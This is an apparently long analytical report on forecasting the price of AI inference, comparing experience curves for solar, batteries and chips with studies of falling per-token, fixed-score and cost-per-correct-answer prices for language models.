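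Average battery pack prices have risen only once in the record, in 2022, when a lithium shortage pushed them up to $151 per kilowatt-hour. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives $139 for 2023, $115 for 2024 and $108 for 2025. The survey reports falls of 20% and 8% for 2024 and 2025, slightly more than these prices imply, probably because it adjusts earlier prices for inflation. BloombergNEF expected prices to fall only 3% in 2026, to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025).

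An experience curve has no term for the price of lithium, so it could not have predicted the rise in battery prices in 2022. At most, its error range could have allowed for one. BloombergNEF attributes the 2025 fall in battery prices partly to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a continuing switch to cheaper lithium iron phosphate cells.

The average also hides large differences. McKerracher reports that packs in China cost $84 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Packs for stationary storage cost $70 after falling 45% in one year, according to ESS News' *BNEF*. A forecaster who used the average pack price to estimate the cost of a grid battery would have been more than 50% too high. Averages across AI models can mislead in the same way when customers switch between expensive and cheap models.

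### Semiconductors

Chips have the steepest long-run price declines in Lafond and colleagues' data. The price of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year over 38 years, and the price of DRAM, the working memory in computers, fell by 36% a year over 37 years. Transistors became about 100 million times cheaper and DRAM more than nine million times cheaper. The fitted learning rates are 44% for transistors and 38% for DRAM.

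Memory prices were much more erratic than transistor prices. With a noise measure K of 0.383 for DRAM, a one-year forecast has a median of 64% of today's price and a 95% range from 30% to 136%. On these figures, prices would rise in about one year out of eight despite the long decline.

Measured trends in chip prices depend on how statisticians account for better chips. Suppose a manufacturer sells a processor for $300, then releases one twice as fast at the same price without cutting the price of the old one. An index that tracks each model's price over time shows no change, although the price of a given amount of computing has halved. Statisticians can instead estimate how much buyers pay for speed and other features and adjust for them (a hedonic index). This index would show a fall, but the size of the fall depends on how they measure performance. Economists dispute how much of this improvement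 official price indexes miss, which affects whether processor prices seem to have stalled or kept falling.

The slowdown in the fall of transistor costs is easier to explain. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the improvement in chips as a series of overlapping S-curves, with each new technique taking over as the previous one levels off. It also cites Rock's law, by which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. If manufacturers double the number of transistors on a given area every two years, it quadruples in the four years that the factory's cost takes to double, so the factory cost per transistor halves. If doubling the density takes four years, the factory cost per transistor stops falling.

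Density gains have slowed. Since the early 2010s the cost of a transistor has fallen far more slowly than before, and by some industry estimates hardly at all. A time trend fitted to the 38-year record would have forecast that the price would fall to 0.7% of its starting level over the next ten years, and the simple error formula from the previous section gives an upper limit of 3.7%. A decade with little improvement would leave the price far above that limit. A long, steady record narrows the formula's error range, but the formula assumes that the process behind the record continues.

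### Technologies that stayed expensive

Nuclear power is the best-known counterexample. Way and colleagues note that solar, wind and battery deployment has recently grown about as fast as nuclear power did in the 1970s. Costs fell for all three newer technologies but rose for nuclear power. Rapid adoption is therefore weak evidence that a technology will become cheap, and this applies to AI's very rapid adoption too. The error would also be expensive, since in their energy model, replacing fossil fuels mainly with nuclear power costs about $25 trillion more than keeping the present system, at a discount rate of 1.4%.

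Nuclear plants are large and complicated, and builders do much of the work on site. They often have to change the design for a new location or new safety rules, so experience from one plant helps less with the next. A solar factory repeats nearly the same operation millions of times, and a mistake in one batch costs little to correct.

The cost of carbon capture and storage has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use in oil extraction. The prices of coal, oil and gas, adjusted for inflation, are close to what they were 140 years ago. Extraction technology has improved a great deal, but producers have used up the most accessible deposits, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. Way and colleagues state that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation.

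A learning rate can also change partway through a record. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of space launches follows an experience curve closely, but with a break around 2010, after which costs fell faster for each doubling. A curve fitted in 2009 would have underestimated later progress. The study's central forecast is that costs will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040, assuming that payload keeps growing at its average rate since 2010. It also includes scenarios with faster and slower growth. Transistors had the opposite kind of break, after which costs fell more slowly for each doubling. No statistical test can detect a break that hasn't happened yet, so forecasters also have to look for reasons the pace might change.

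### Products that nobody plotted

The data that forecasters use to judge the method under-represent its failures. Lafond and colleagues took their records mostly from experience curves that other researchers had published, and they warn of a strong sample bias, because people tend to plot a product's costs when those costs are falling noticeably. They say that even the traditional rule of 20% per doubling is almost surely a product of this bias in the early examples. They also excluded products whose costs had not clearly fallen, which removed more of the failures.

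Suppose costs fall steadily for 40 of 200 products and stay flat for the rest. If researchers publish curves for all 40 successes but only ten of the others, anyone who later collects the published curves will find that costs fell for 80% of products, when the true share is 20%.

The price of using AI has already fallen steeply, so the relevant comparison is with other products whose prices fell steeply for a few years. It is hard to tell from existing datasets how many of those prices kept falling, because the datasets tend to leave out products whose early decline soon ended. The popular examples, solar and batteries, are also a biased choice, since few people would illustrate a forecasting method's success with a forgotten product.

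A forecaster therefore has to look beyond the hindcasts to judge how likely the cost of AI is to keep falling.

### A checklist to hold against AI

A product's characteristics can help forecast its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024) for products with too little history to fit a curve. The researchers ask experts to rate how complex the design is and how much customisation each component needs, rather than to predict costs, which experts do badly. They then assign the product the range of learning rates seen in similar products. For solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

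Small, modular products carry less risk for each buyer and can spread faster than large centralised ones, as *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains. When a product spreads faster, its cumulative production doubles more often, which favours a falling cost. Faster spread also makes future production harder to predict, which can make the timing of the cost decline less certain.

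The successful cases suggest five conditions to check. The last two concern how well anyone can forecast the cost, whatever the cost itself does.

| Condition | In the successful cases | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard units | Factories make nearly identical solar cells, battery cells and memory chips | Providers run the same model for many customers, but replace models often |
| Mass production with little customisation | Each unit needs little or no separate design work | Running a model qualifies; fitting it into a particular business often does not |
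| A stable measure of output | A watt or a bit of memory means much the same from year to year | A token from a better model can accomplish more, and customers then give it harder work |
| A long record of costs | Solar and chip records cover about four decades, though mostly of prices | Records cover a few years, and outsiders seldom know providers' costs |
| A usable count of production | Manufacturers ship units that analysts can add up | Tokens and completed tasks give different totals |

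The table is a matter of judgement, and a product can fail some of these conditions and still become cheap. Processors, for example, improved enormously without an agreed measure of their output. But when the measure is unstable, a forecaster may be unable to tell whether the cost has fallen or the product has changed.

Experience curves also suit some parts of an AI service better than others. Running a model is repetitive and uses mass-produced chips, so it looks more like making solar modules than building nuclear plants. Connecting the model to a hospital's records, training the hospital's staff and agreeing who is responsible for mistakes is closer to a construction project, because the requirements differ at every site. A learning rate estimated for running models should not be applied to this setup work.

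## Choosing what to measure: a token, a test score or a finished task

Unlike a watt of solar capacity, a token does more useful work as models improve. A forecaster therefore has to decide what to hold fixed while the price changes: a token, a model of a given size, a score on a test or a finished task.

Researchers find that AI gets cheaper by anywhere from less than 20% a year to more than 98%, depending on whether they measure the price of a token, a test score or a finished task. They usually give the result as a factor, so a fivefold fall means a drop of 80%, and a tenfold fall means 90%. Solar modules have become cheaper by a factor of about 1.1 a year, and transistors by about 1.6. The AI estimates are all time trends, so none of them gives a learning rate.

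### A token or a model

The list price of a token is the easiest measure to track. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold, or about fourfold a year. The median price in the same dataset fell at a similar rate, from roughly $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026.

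Both comparisons depend on which models are on the list. Prices in the dataset range from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, and the median drops whenever developers release a lot of small, cheap models, whether or not anybody uses them. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead used weekly purchase records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. Buyers took most of the improvement as better models rather than cheaper tokens.

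AI gets cheaper mainly when new models arrive, so a customer who stays with an old one gets little of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of their weekly observations. An index that follows each model from week to week fell by 14% a year with all models weighted equally. The index rose by about 11% a year when models were weighted by tokens, because the sellers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised low launch prices after customers had adopted them.

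Gartner (2026), a consultancy that sells technology advice to businesses, holds the size of the model fixed. It forecasts that in 2030 providers will pay over 90% less than in 2025 to run a model with one trillion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. That means costs would fall by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The forecast covers only providers' costs, and Gartner expects providers to keep part of the saving rather than pass it all on to customers.

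One of the main reasons AI gets cheaper is that small models catch up with older, larger ones, and an estimate that holds model size fixed leaves this out. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) cites a model with one billion parameters that outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier. A fixed-size estimate mostly captures better chips and better ways of running models on them, and Gartner may be too cautious even about those gains. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in its *Data Insights* series that capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work, before counting any fall in the price of computing.

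### The price of a given test score

To account for quality, researchers choose a test score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it over time. Claims about how fast AI is getting cheaper are usually based on this fixed-performance price, and estimates of it differ widely.

Appenzeller, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tracked the price of models that reached a given score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One score was 42, which is low given that random guessing earns about 25. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could reach it, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, reached it for $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. At a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about twelvefold a year.

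The firm invests in AI companies, and the method was rough. Appenzeller averaged input and output prices, considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and relied partly on scores reported by the developers. The starting price came from a seller with no competitor at that level. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-3 to $20 by September 2022, so one price cut on an unchanged product accounts for a factor of three in the decline.

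That price comes from a broader study by Epoch AI, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). The institute chose milestones on six tests, such as GPT-4's score on each. For each milestone, it fitted a line through the logarithms of the prices of successively cheaper models that reached it. Prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year.

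The 900-fold figure comes from the steepest line in the data, which runs through only four models, released between May and December 2024. Their prices fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, or about 60-fold in seven months, and a full year at that pace would produce a fall of roughly 900-fold. The 40-fold figure also depends on a fitted line. The actual prices fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 26-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist.

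Both studies use the price per token and ignore how many tokens a model needs. This makes newer models look too cheap, because many of them write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first released in 2025, corrected for this. They multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a test, which gives the cost of running the whole test. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. For each test they fitted the equation

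log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years. The logit of a score is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches the scale near the top, where each extra point is harder to earn. The coefficient of interest is β₂, the yearly change in log cost at a given score. On GPQA-Diamond it is about −1.67, and e^1.67 is 5.3, so the cost fell 5.3-fold a year.

Their main sample leaves out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, since a careful buyer would ignore it. The last column shows the results with those models included.

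| Test | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Data points | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues sum this up as a five- to tenfold fall a year. A factor below 1 means that the cost rose, so the software data are compatible with no progress. That is unfortunate, because fixing software is the closest of these tests to paid work. The intervals also describe only the past rate. The regression fits a line through cost levels, so a forecast from it would need a wider range.

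The rate also depends heavily on the score. When they sorted models by their GPQA-Diamond results, the cost of reaching the highest band fell 31-fold a year, and the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. They suggest that different techniques may be lowering costs at the top. Another likely reason is that the first model to reach a new score is often expensive and nobody has yet tried to make it efficient, so the early savings are large. For a business that uses AI for something simple, most of the price fall may already have happened, so a forecast for that business should not use the top band's rate.

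An estimate from August 2026 shows how much one expensive early model can affect the measured fall in cost. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and tracked the cheapest model above each of several scores. The median fall was 73-fold a year. Giving more weight to the scores with the tightest fits raised the estimate to about 32,000-fold, but leaving out a single score reduced it to 27-fold. He traces the jump to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was very expensive and used many tokens, so almost any later model that matched it seemed very cheap by comparison.

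He counted tokens, as Gundlach and colleagues did, and still found a far steeper fall, so token counting can't explain the whole gap between their result and Epoch AI's. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute the gap to their data starting later and including many more models per test.

Zhang and colleagues have the newest data, which run to October 2026. They estimated a hedonic index, which adjusts prices for quality as statisticians do for faster processors. It holds constant a model's capability, its speed, the length of text it can handle, whether it reasons before answering and whether anyone can download it. The adjusted price fell by 71% a year, or 3.4-fold. This is slower than most of the other estimates, probably because the index gives more weight to the most-used models instead of following the cheapest model at each score. That seems closer to what businesses pay, though OpenRouter's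 customers are unusually willing to switch and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts. The index still measures the price per token, so it misses any growth in the number of tokens per task.

### What made a given score cheaper

A price can fall because chips improve, because software needs less computing for the same result, or because sellers accept thinner margins. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many firms compete to serve these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the computing. A fall in those prices therefore mostly reflects technical progress, and if the prices of closed models fall faster, the difference points to competition.

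They assume that hardware gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. They divide the open-weight rate by this factor and attribute the remainder, about threefold a year, to algorithms. "Algorithms" here covers every technical gain other than hardware, including better training data and designs that use only part of the model for each token. The table applies the same method to their published rates, with open and closed models together as the total.

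| Yearly factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Remainder, attributed to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| **Total (the factors multiplied)** | **5.3** | **11.7** |

The algorithm figure is almost the same on both tests and doesn't depend much on the hardware assumption. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, and using that number would still give an algorithm figure of about threefold. Competition accounts for little of the fall on GPQA-Diamond but a lot of it on AIME. Sellers cannot cut their margins forever. If margins stopped shrinking and nothing else changed, the AIME rate would drop from 11.7-fold to 4.7-fold a year.

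The factors in this split are uncertain. The 90% interval for open-weight models on AIME runs from 1.9 to 11.3. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best buys, the fall on GPQA-Diamond was 1.2-fold a year, and the interval included a rise. They think the developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed.

### How tests exaggerate the fall

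Two models with the same test score may not be equally useful, though a fixed-performance price assumes they are. Test questions and answers circulate online and end up in training data, and developers have a commercial reason to train towards well-known tests. Appenzeller makes the same point about MMLU.

Training on test questions probably inflates later models' scores more than earlier ones', which distorts the trend in a way that equal inflation would not. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, months before GPQA was published, so its developers could not have trained it on those questions. Developers of the cheaper models that later matched its score could have. Part of the measured fall in price may therefore apply only to doing well on GPQA, and not to the work that customers want done.

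Distillation makes this worse. A developer uses a large model to generate answers and reasoning, then trains a small model to imitate them. The small model is much cheaper to run, and the saving is often real. But *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on tests. Denain suggests that the fast fall in costs might partly be an artefact of using tests to measure capability. He also calls Epoch AI's 2025 price study less than ideal evidence, because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually exposed to contamination.

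In the price data behind that study, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model trained partly on text that other models had generated, is the last and cheapest point on nine of the 21 price lines, all for science, mathematics or coding tests. It does not set the price on any of the lines based on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. If Phi 4 is worse at ordinary work than its test scores imply, all nine lines are too steep.

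A cheap model might match an expensive one on a public language test but make more mistakes in the indemnity clauses that the translation agency in the earlier example handles. Published prices would then show a large saving that the agency could not use. The agency could check for this by running both models on old contracts that have never been online. Nobody has a good estimate of how much test-based measures overstate the fall in prices overall, so it is safest to treat the measured rates of decline as upper limits for work unlike the tests.

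### The cost of a correct answer

A business pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, include them with a simple formula:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt succeeds

If a model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in five, a correct answer costs 50 cents on average. This average is the model's cost-of-pass. A model that costs 30 cents per attempt but succeeds nine times in ten has a cost-of-pass of about 33 cents, so it is cheaper per correct answer despite its higher price per attempt. Calculating this requires both the price and the success rate. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass.

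The study tested ten models on six sets of problems and compared their cost with that of hiring a human expert. For AIME, a mathematics contest, it based the expert's time per problem on the contest's rules. For each problem, it counted the cost of the model or the expert, whichever was cheaper. With GPT-4o available, an AIME problem cost an average of $14.01. The average fell to $2.85 with the reasoning model o1 and $2.03 with the later o3-mini, although reasoning models cost more per token and use more tokens. Both o1 and a small Llama model could do two-digit addition, but o1 cost about 400 times as much.

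Erol and colleagues fitted the curve a × e^(−bt) + c to the lowest available cost, which falls towards a lower limit c. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the part of the cost above that limit halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. These rates are equivalent to 24-fold and 3.2-fold falls a year. On simpler sums and on knowledge questions, costs dropped sharply with the early models and then levelled off.

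The AIME figure is much lower than the 11.7-fold figure that Gundlach and colleagues report for a similar exam. The two studies cover different periods and also treat failure differently. When no model can solve a problem, Erol and colleagues count the expert's fee, which cheaper tokens don't reduce. This better reflects a real service, where someone has to deal with the cases that AI gets wrong.

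The large cost reductions came from new models, while common techniques for improving a model's answers seldom saved money. Asking the model three or four times and taking the most common answer saved nothing on any of the six sets. Having the model criticise and revise its own work cut the cost by 25% on GPQA-Diamond and 7% on a test of social bias, but saved nothing on the other four.

Cost-of-pass still leaves out part of the cost of a finished task, because it assumes that checking answers is free. Checking is nearly free for a mathematics problem with an answer key, but not for a translated contract.

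Put side by side, the estimates look like this. A factor of 1 would mean no change.

| What stays fixed | Source | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token, average price paid | Zhang and colleagues | 2024–26 | 1.2-fold |
| A token, list price | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | 2020–25 | about 4-fold |
| A model of one trillion parameters | Gartner (forecast) | 2025–30 | 1.6-fold |
| Capability and other features, price per token | Zhang and colleagues | 2024–26 | 3.4-fold |
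| A low MMLU score, price per token | Appenzeller | 2021–24 | 10-fold |
| Scores on six tests, price per token | Epoch AI | 2021–25 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Scores on three tests, cost of running the test | Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–25 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Score on a combined index, cost of running it | Ruiloba Portilla | to 2026 | 73-fold (median) |
| A correct answer to a hard mathematics problem | Erol and colleagues | 2024–25 | 3- to 24-fold |

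The translation agency paid $10 for the AI work on one contract. After two years, it would pay $6.89 for the same work if its costs followed the average price paid per token, 84 cents if they followed the capability-adjusted price, and 10 cents if they fell tenfold a year. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by less than $7, which is little on a $400 bill. The choice of measure matters far more when AI makes up a large share of a service's cost.

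### Why the best models cost more to run

Companies that use AI heavily often find their bills going up, and the cost of running frontier models, the most capable at a given date, shows the same pattern. Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test, and found that it rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Each test had only five to seven record-holders, but the upward trend is clear. Better models tend to be larger and to reason at greater length, which makes them more expensive to run. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast.

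Gartner estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. It expects total spending on inference to rise because token use will grow faster than token costs fall.

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, whether AI was becoming more expensive relative to the people it might replace. He used data from METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can do. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Ord divided the model's cost of doing a task of that length by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate for AI.

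At their cheapest, the models cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that there is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that practical use will lag further and further behind what AI can do in a test.

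He acknowledges that his evidence is thin. The chart covered only a handful of models, and METR had estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the price of o1, so the true figures could be several times lower. An hourly rate read off a budget may also greatly overstate the cost of a typical task, because the budget has to cover the most expensive tasks that a model completes.

Ord has a more fundamental reason to expect the burden to last. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he says another of his essays shows that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, scales much worse than either inference or initial training. If so, developers will have to get more of their future gains by letting models work longer on each request, which raises the cost of every use.

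In a February 2026 reply, Denain accepts that new abilities often arrive with a high cost per use but doubts that the cost stays high. Every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out, so the comparison could not show how cheap the same ability became afterwards. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to get roughly 27% of the answers right. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token from the newer model cost nearly three times as much, so a forecaster tracking token prices would have seen an increase, but the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months.

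Denain estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. If a job costs $50,000 when AI can first do it, a tenfold annual fall would bring the price to $500 in two years. He also thinks the evidence on reinforcement learning is too thin to support Ord's conclusion, since it relies on a few points read from charts with unlabelled axes. He thinks the fall in costs might slow, because below some size a model probably cannot be a capable agent however its developers train it. He promised a more rigorous analysis soon, but it is not among the studies that Epoch AI published between mid-September and early December 2026.

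Ord and Denain can both be right, because they mostly describe different purchases. Suppose the hardest task that AI can do today costs $100. If frontier costs rise fivefold a year while the cost of any fixed ability falls to a fifth, then next year the hardest task will cost $500 and today's task will cost $20. A firm's bill will fall sharply if it repeats the same work, but rise if it always wants the best available model.

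Their real disagreement is about whether the newest abilities are getting more expensive relative to human work. Rising cost per task can't settle this because it has two possible causes, which Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates. Models may be taking on larger tasks, or they may be spending more on computing relative to what a person would cost for the same task. If an agent moves from jobs that take a person one hour to jobs that take four, and its cost per job rises from $10 to $30, its cost per hour of human work falls from $10 to $7.50. AI becomes less competitive only if its cost rises faster than the human cost of the same tasks.

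Which price to forecast therefore depends on how a service's buyers behave, which varies by trade. Zhang and colleagues found that in programming a leading model's share of tokens halves about every nine weeks, as developers move to newer models. A forecast of the cost of software work should follow the prices of the models programmers buy, which may not fall. In translation the leading model's share does not decline, which suggests that translators have found models that are good enough. The fixed-performance price is a better basis for forecasting their costs, but they have to switch models to benefit when it falls. An agency that keeps its current model will probably go on paying about what it pays now.

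## Forecasting the price of AI inference from a short record

An experience curve for AI inference needs a record of cost and some measure of cumulative production. Nobody appears to have published such a curve. The closest is *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, which fits token prices against time. Prices halved every 1.1 years among its cheapest models, every 1.6 years in the middle tier and every 3.6 years among flagship models. The fits are loose, and time explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices. The paper also sorts models into tiers partly by price, so a flagship that drops below $5 per million tokens leaves its tier, and the tier's trend doesn't include that price cut.

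### What counts as experience

Experience could mean the tokens that providers have served, the computing power they have installed or the research that developers have done.

Tokens are the closest match to Wright's airplanes, but nobody publishes a consistent total, and growth is erratic. Paid use of large models rose 79% between October and November 2026 while average prices fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Buyers probably used more tokens partly because they had become cheaper, but in an experience curve, the extra use would count as a cause of the price cut.

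Volume can also lower the cost of a token for reasons unrelated to experience. A chip that handles many requests at once spreads its cost over all of them. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test in which cost fell 2.6-fold as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. That is a fall of about 31% for each doubling of load, which is easy to mistake for a learning rate. Unlike savings from experience, however, much of this saving would disappear if the provider lost half its customers.

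Computing power is easier to count. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But developers use some of those chips for training and experiments, and a count of chips leaves out software improvements.

Research effort is probably the measure of experience that best matches the cause of the technical gains, since most of them come from better models and software. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures it by the number of staff at leading AI developers, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in research input, Tadepalli finds that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. That is equivalent to a learning rate of 52% (95% interval 27% to 83%), excluding gains from hardware.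 Because the calculation only compares two growth rates, it assumes that research drives efficiency and cannot test whether it does.

The learning rate depends heavily on how experience is measured. Suppose the price of a given ability falls fivefold a year. The exponent b is the yearly fall in log price divided by the yearly growth in the log of cumulative experience. If cumulative use grows tenfold a year, b is 1.61/2.30, or 0.70, and the learning rate is 38%. If it grows threefold, b is 1.61/1.10, or 1.46, and the learning rate is 64%. The table adds the other two measures, assuming that their cumulative totals grow at the measures' recent growth rates. The growth rates for tokens are only illustrations.

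| Measure of experience | Growth per year | Implied learning rate | Five-year price fall if the measure only doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens served, fast growth | 10-fold | 38% | 11-fold |
| Tokens served, slower growth | 3-fold | 64% | 160-fold |
| Computing power | 2.5-fold | 70% | 440-fold |
| Research effort | 2.4-fold | 73% | 650-fold |

Every row fits the record equally well, and if past growth continued, every row would give the same five-year fall of 3,125-fold. The forecasts differ only if growth slows. The last column puts tokens at a slight disadvantage, because slowing from tenfold growth to doubling is a much bigger change than slowing from 2.5-fold. Still, a forecaster who expects AI use to level off has to choose a row, and past prices don't help with that choice.

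A learning rate of 70% suggests that something besides accumulated computing power is lowering the price, since transistors, one of the fastest-improving products on record, had a rate of 44%. The rate for hardware alone looks much more ordinary. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, which implies a learning rate of about 26% if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year. It seems better to forecast hardware and software separately, using chip sales for hardware and research effort for software, than to fit both to a single curve.

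A change in growth could in principle show which measure is right, and growth in new computing power did slow, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. If computing power were the right measure, a price that had been falling tenfold a year should have slowed to a little over threefold, perhaps after a delay. The price records differ too much to test this. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that the decline sped up in May 2024, when new models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek set off a price war. The paper's index of quality per dollar then rose less than 4% in the year to late 2025, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving a given test score was still falling five- to tenfold a year.

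### Five years from 20 months

Gundlach and colleagues use 20 months of prices to estimate that the cost of reaching a given GPQA-Diamond score falls by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. To project future costs, a forecaster raises this yearly factor to the power of the number of years, so any error in it compounds.

| Years ahead | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
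|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4-fold | 5.3-fold | 11.5-fold |
| 2 | 6-fold | 28-fold | 133-fold |
| 3 | 15-fold | 150-fold | 1,530-fold |
| 5 | 88-fold | 4,200-fold | 204,000-fold |

After five years, the top of the range is more than 2,000 times the bottom, and even this range leaves out future surprises. Farmer and Lafond found a link between how fast a price falls and how noisy its changes are. If that link held for a price falling this quickly, the five-year range would run from about 9-fold to 2 million-fold. Such a rapid fall is far outside their data, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much the table leaves out.

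Analysts' choices matter about as much as the statistics. In an earlier draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues applied several methods to open-weight models and got estimates of the yearly fall in price that ranged from about 3-fold to 12-fold. Over five years, those rates would compound to falls of about 240-fold and 250,000-fold.

For some purposes this hardly matters, because the translation agency's $10 AI bill would fall to 11 cents at the low end and a tiny fraction of a cent at the high end.

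When AI will become affordable is also less uncertain than its price in a given year. Suppose AI can do a job but costs 100 times as much as a person. At the central rate, its cost would fall to the person's in 2.8 years, compared with 5.1 years at the slow end of the interval and 1.9 years at the fast end. A business could plan around a range of about three years, but not around a 2,000-fold range in price.

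### The tenfold claim, two years on

In November 2024, Appenzeller claimed that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold a year. On that trend, a model scoring 42 on MMLU, which then cost $0.06 per million tokens, would cost $0.0006 two years later.

Prices have not fallen nearly that fast. Llama 3.2 3B, the model that set the 2024 price, cost $0.02 in mid-2026. It was the 17th cheapest of 3,501 chat models by input price, according to Maxim AI's *Llama 3.2 3B Instruct*. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* covered 318 models in March 2026, and the lowest input price among them was $0.01.

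A second check uses GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond. In Epoch AI's data, the cheapest model that matched this score in December 2024 cost $0.12. Mistral NeMo, which also matched it, cost about $0.022 in May 2026, according to Future AGI's *DeepInfra models & pricing*.

| Level of ability | Price in late 2024 | Price in 2026 | Price on the tenfold trend | Actual yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score of 42, same model | $0.06 | $0.02 (May) | $0.002 | 2.1-fold |
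| MMLU score of 42, cheapest model on sale | $0.06 | $0.01 (March) | $0.003 | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-4's GPQA-Diamond score | $0.12 | $0.022 (May) | $0.005 | 3.3-fold |

The middle row favors the claim by assuming that the cheapest model on sale reaches the score. A cheaper model than Mistral NeMo may also match GPT-4, but even a price of $0.01 in March would mean a fall of only about sevenfold a year. The lowest price would have had to drop another 17-fold between March and November, while chip rents were rising, to return to the trend for the MMLU score. Zhang and colleagues' capability-adjusted index, which runs to October 2026, fell only 3.4-fold a year.

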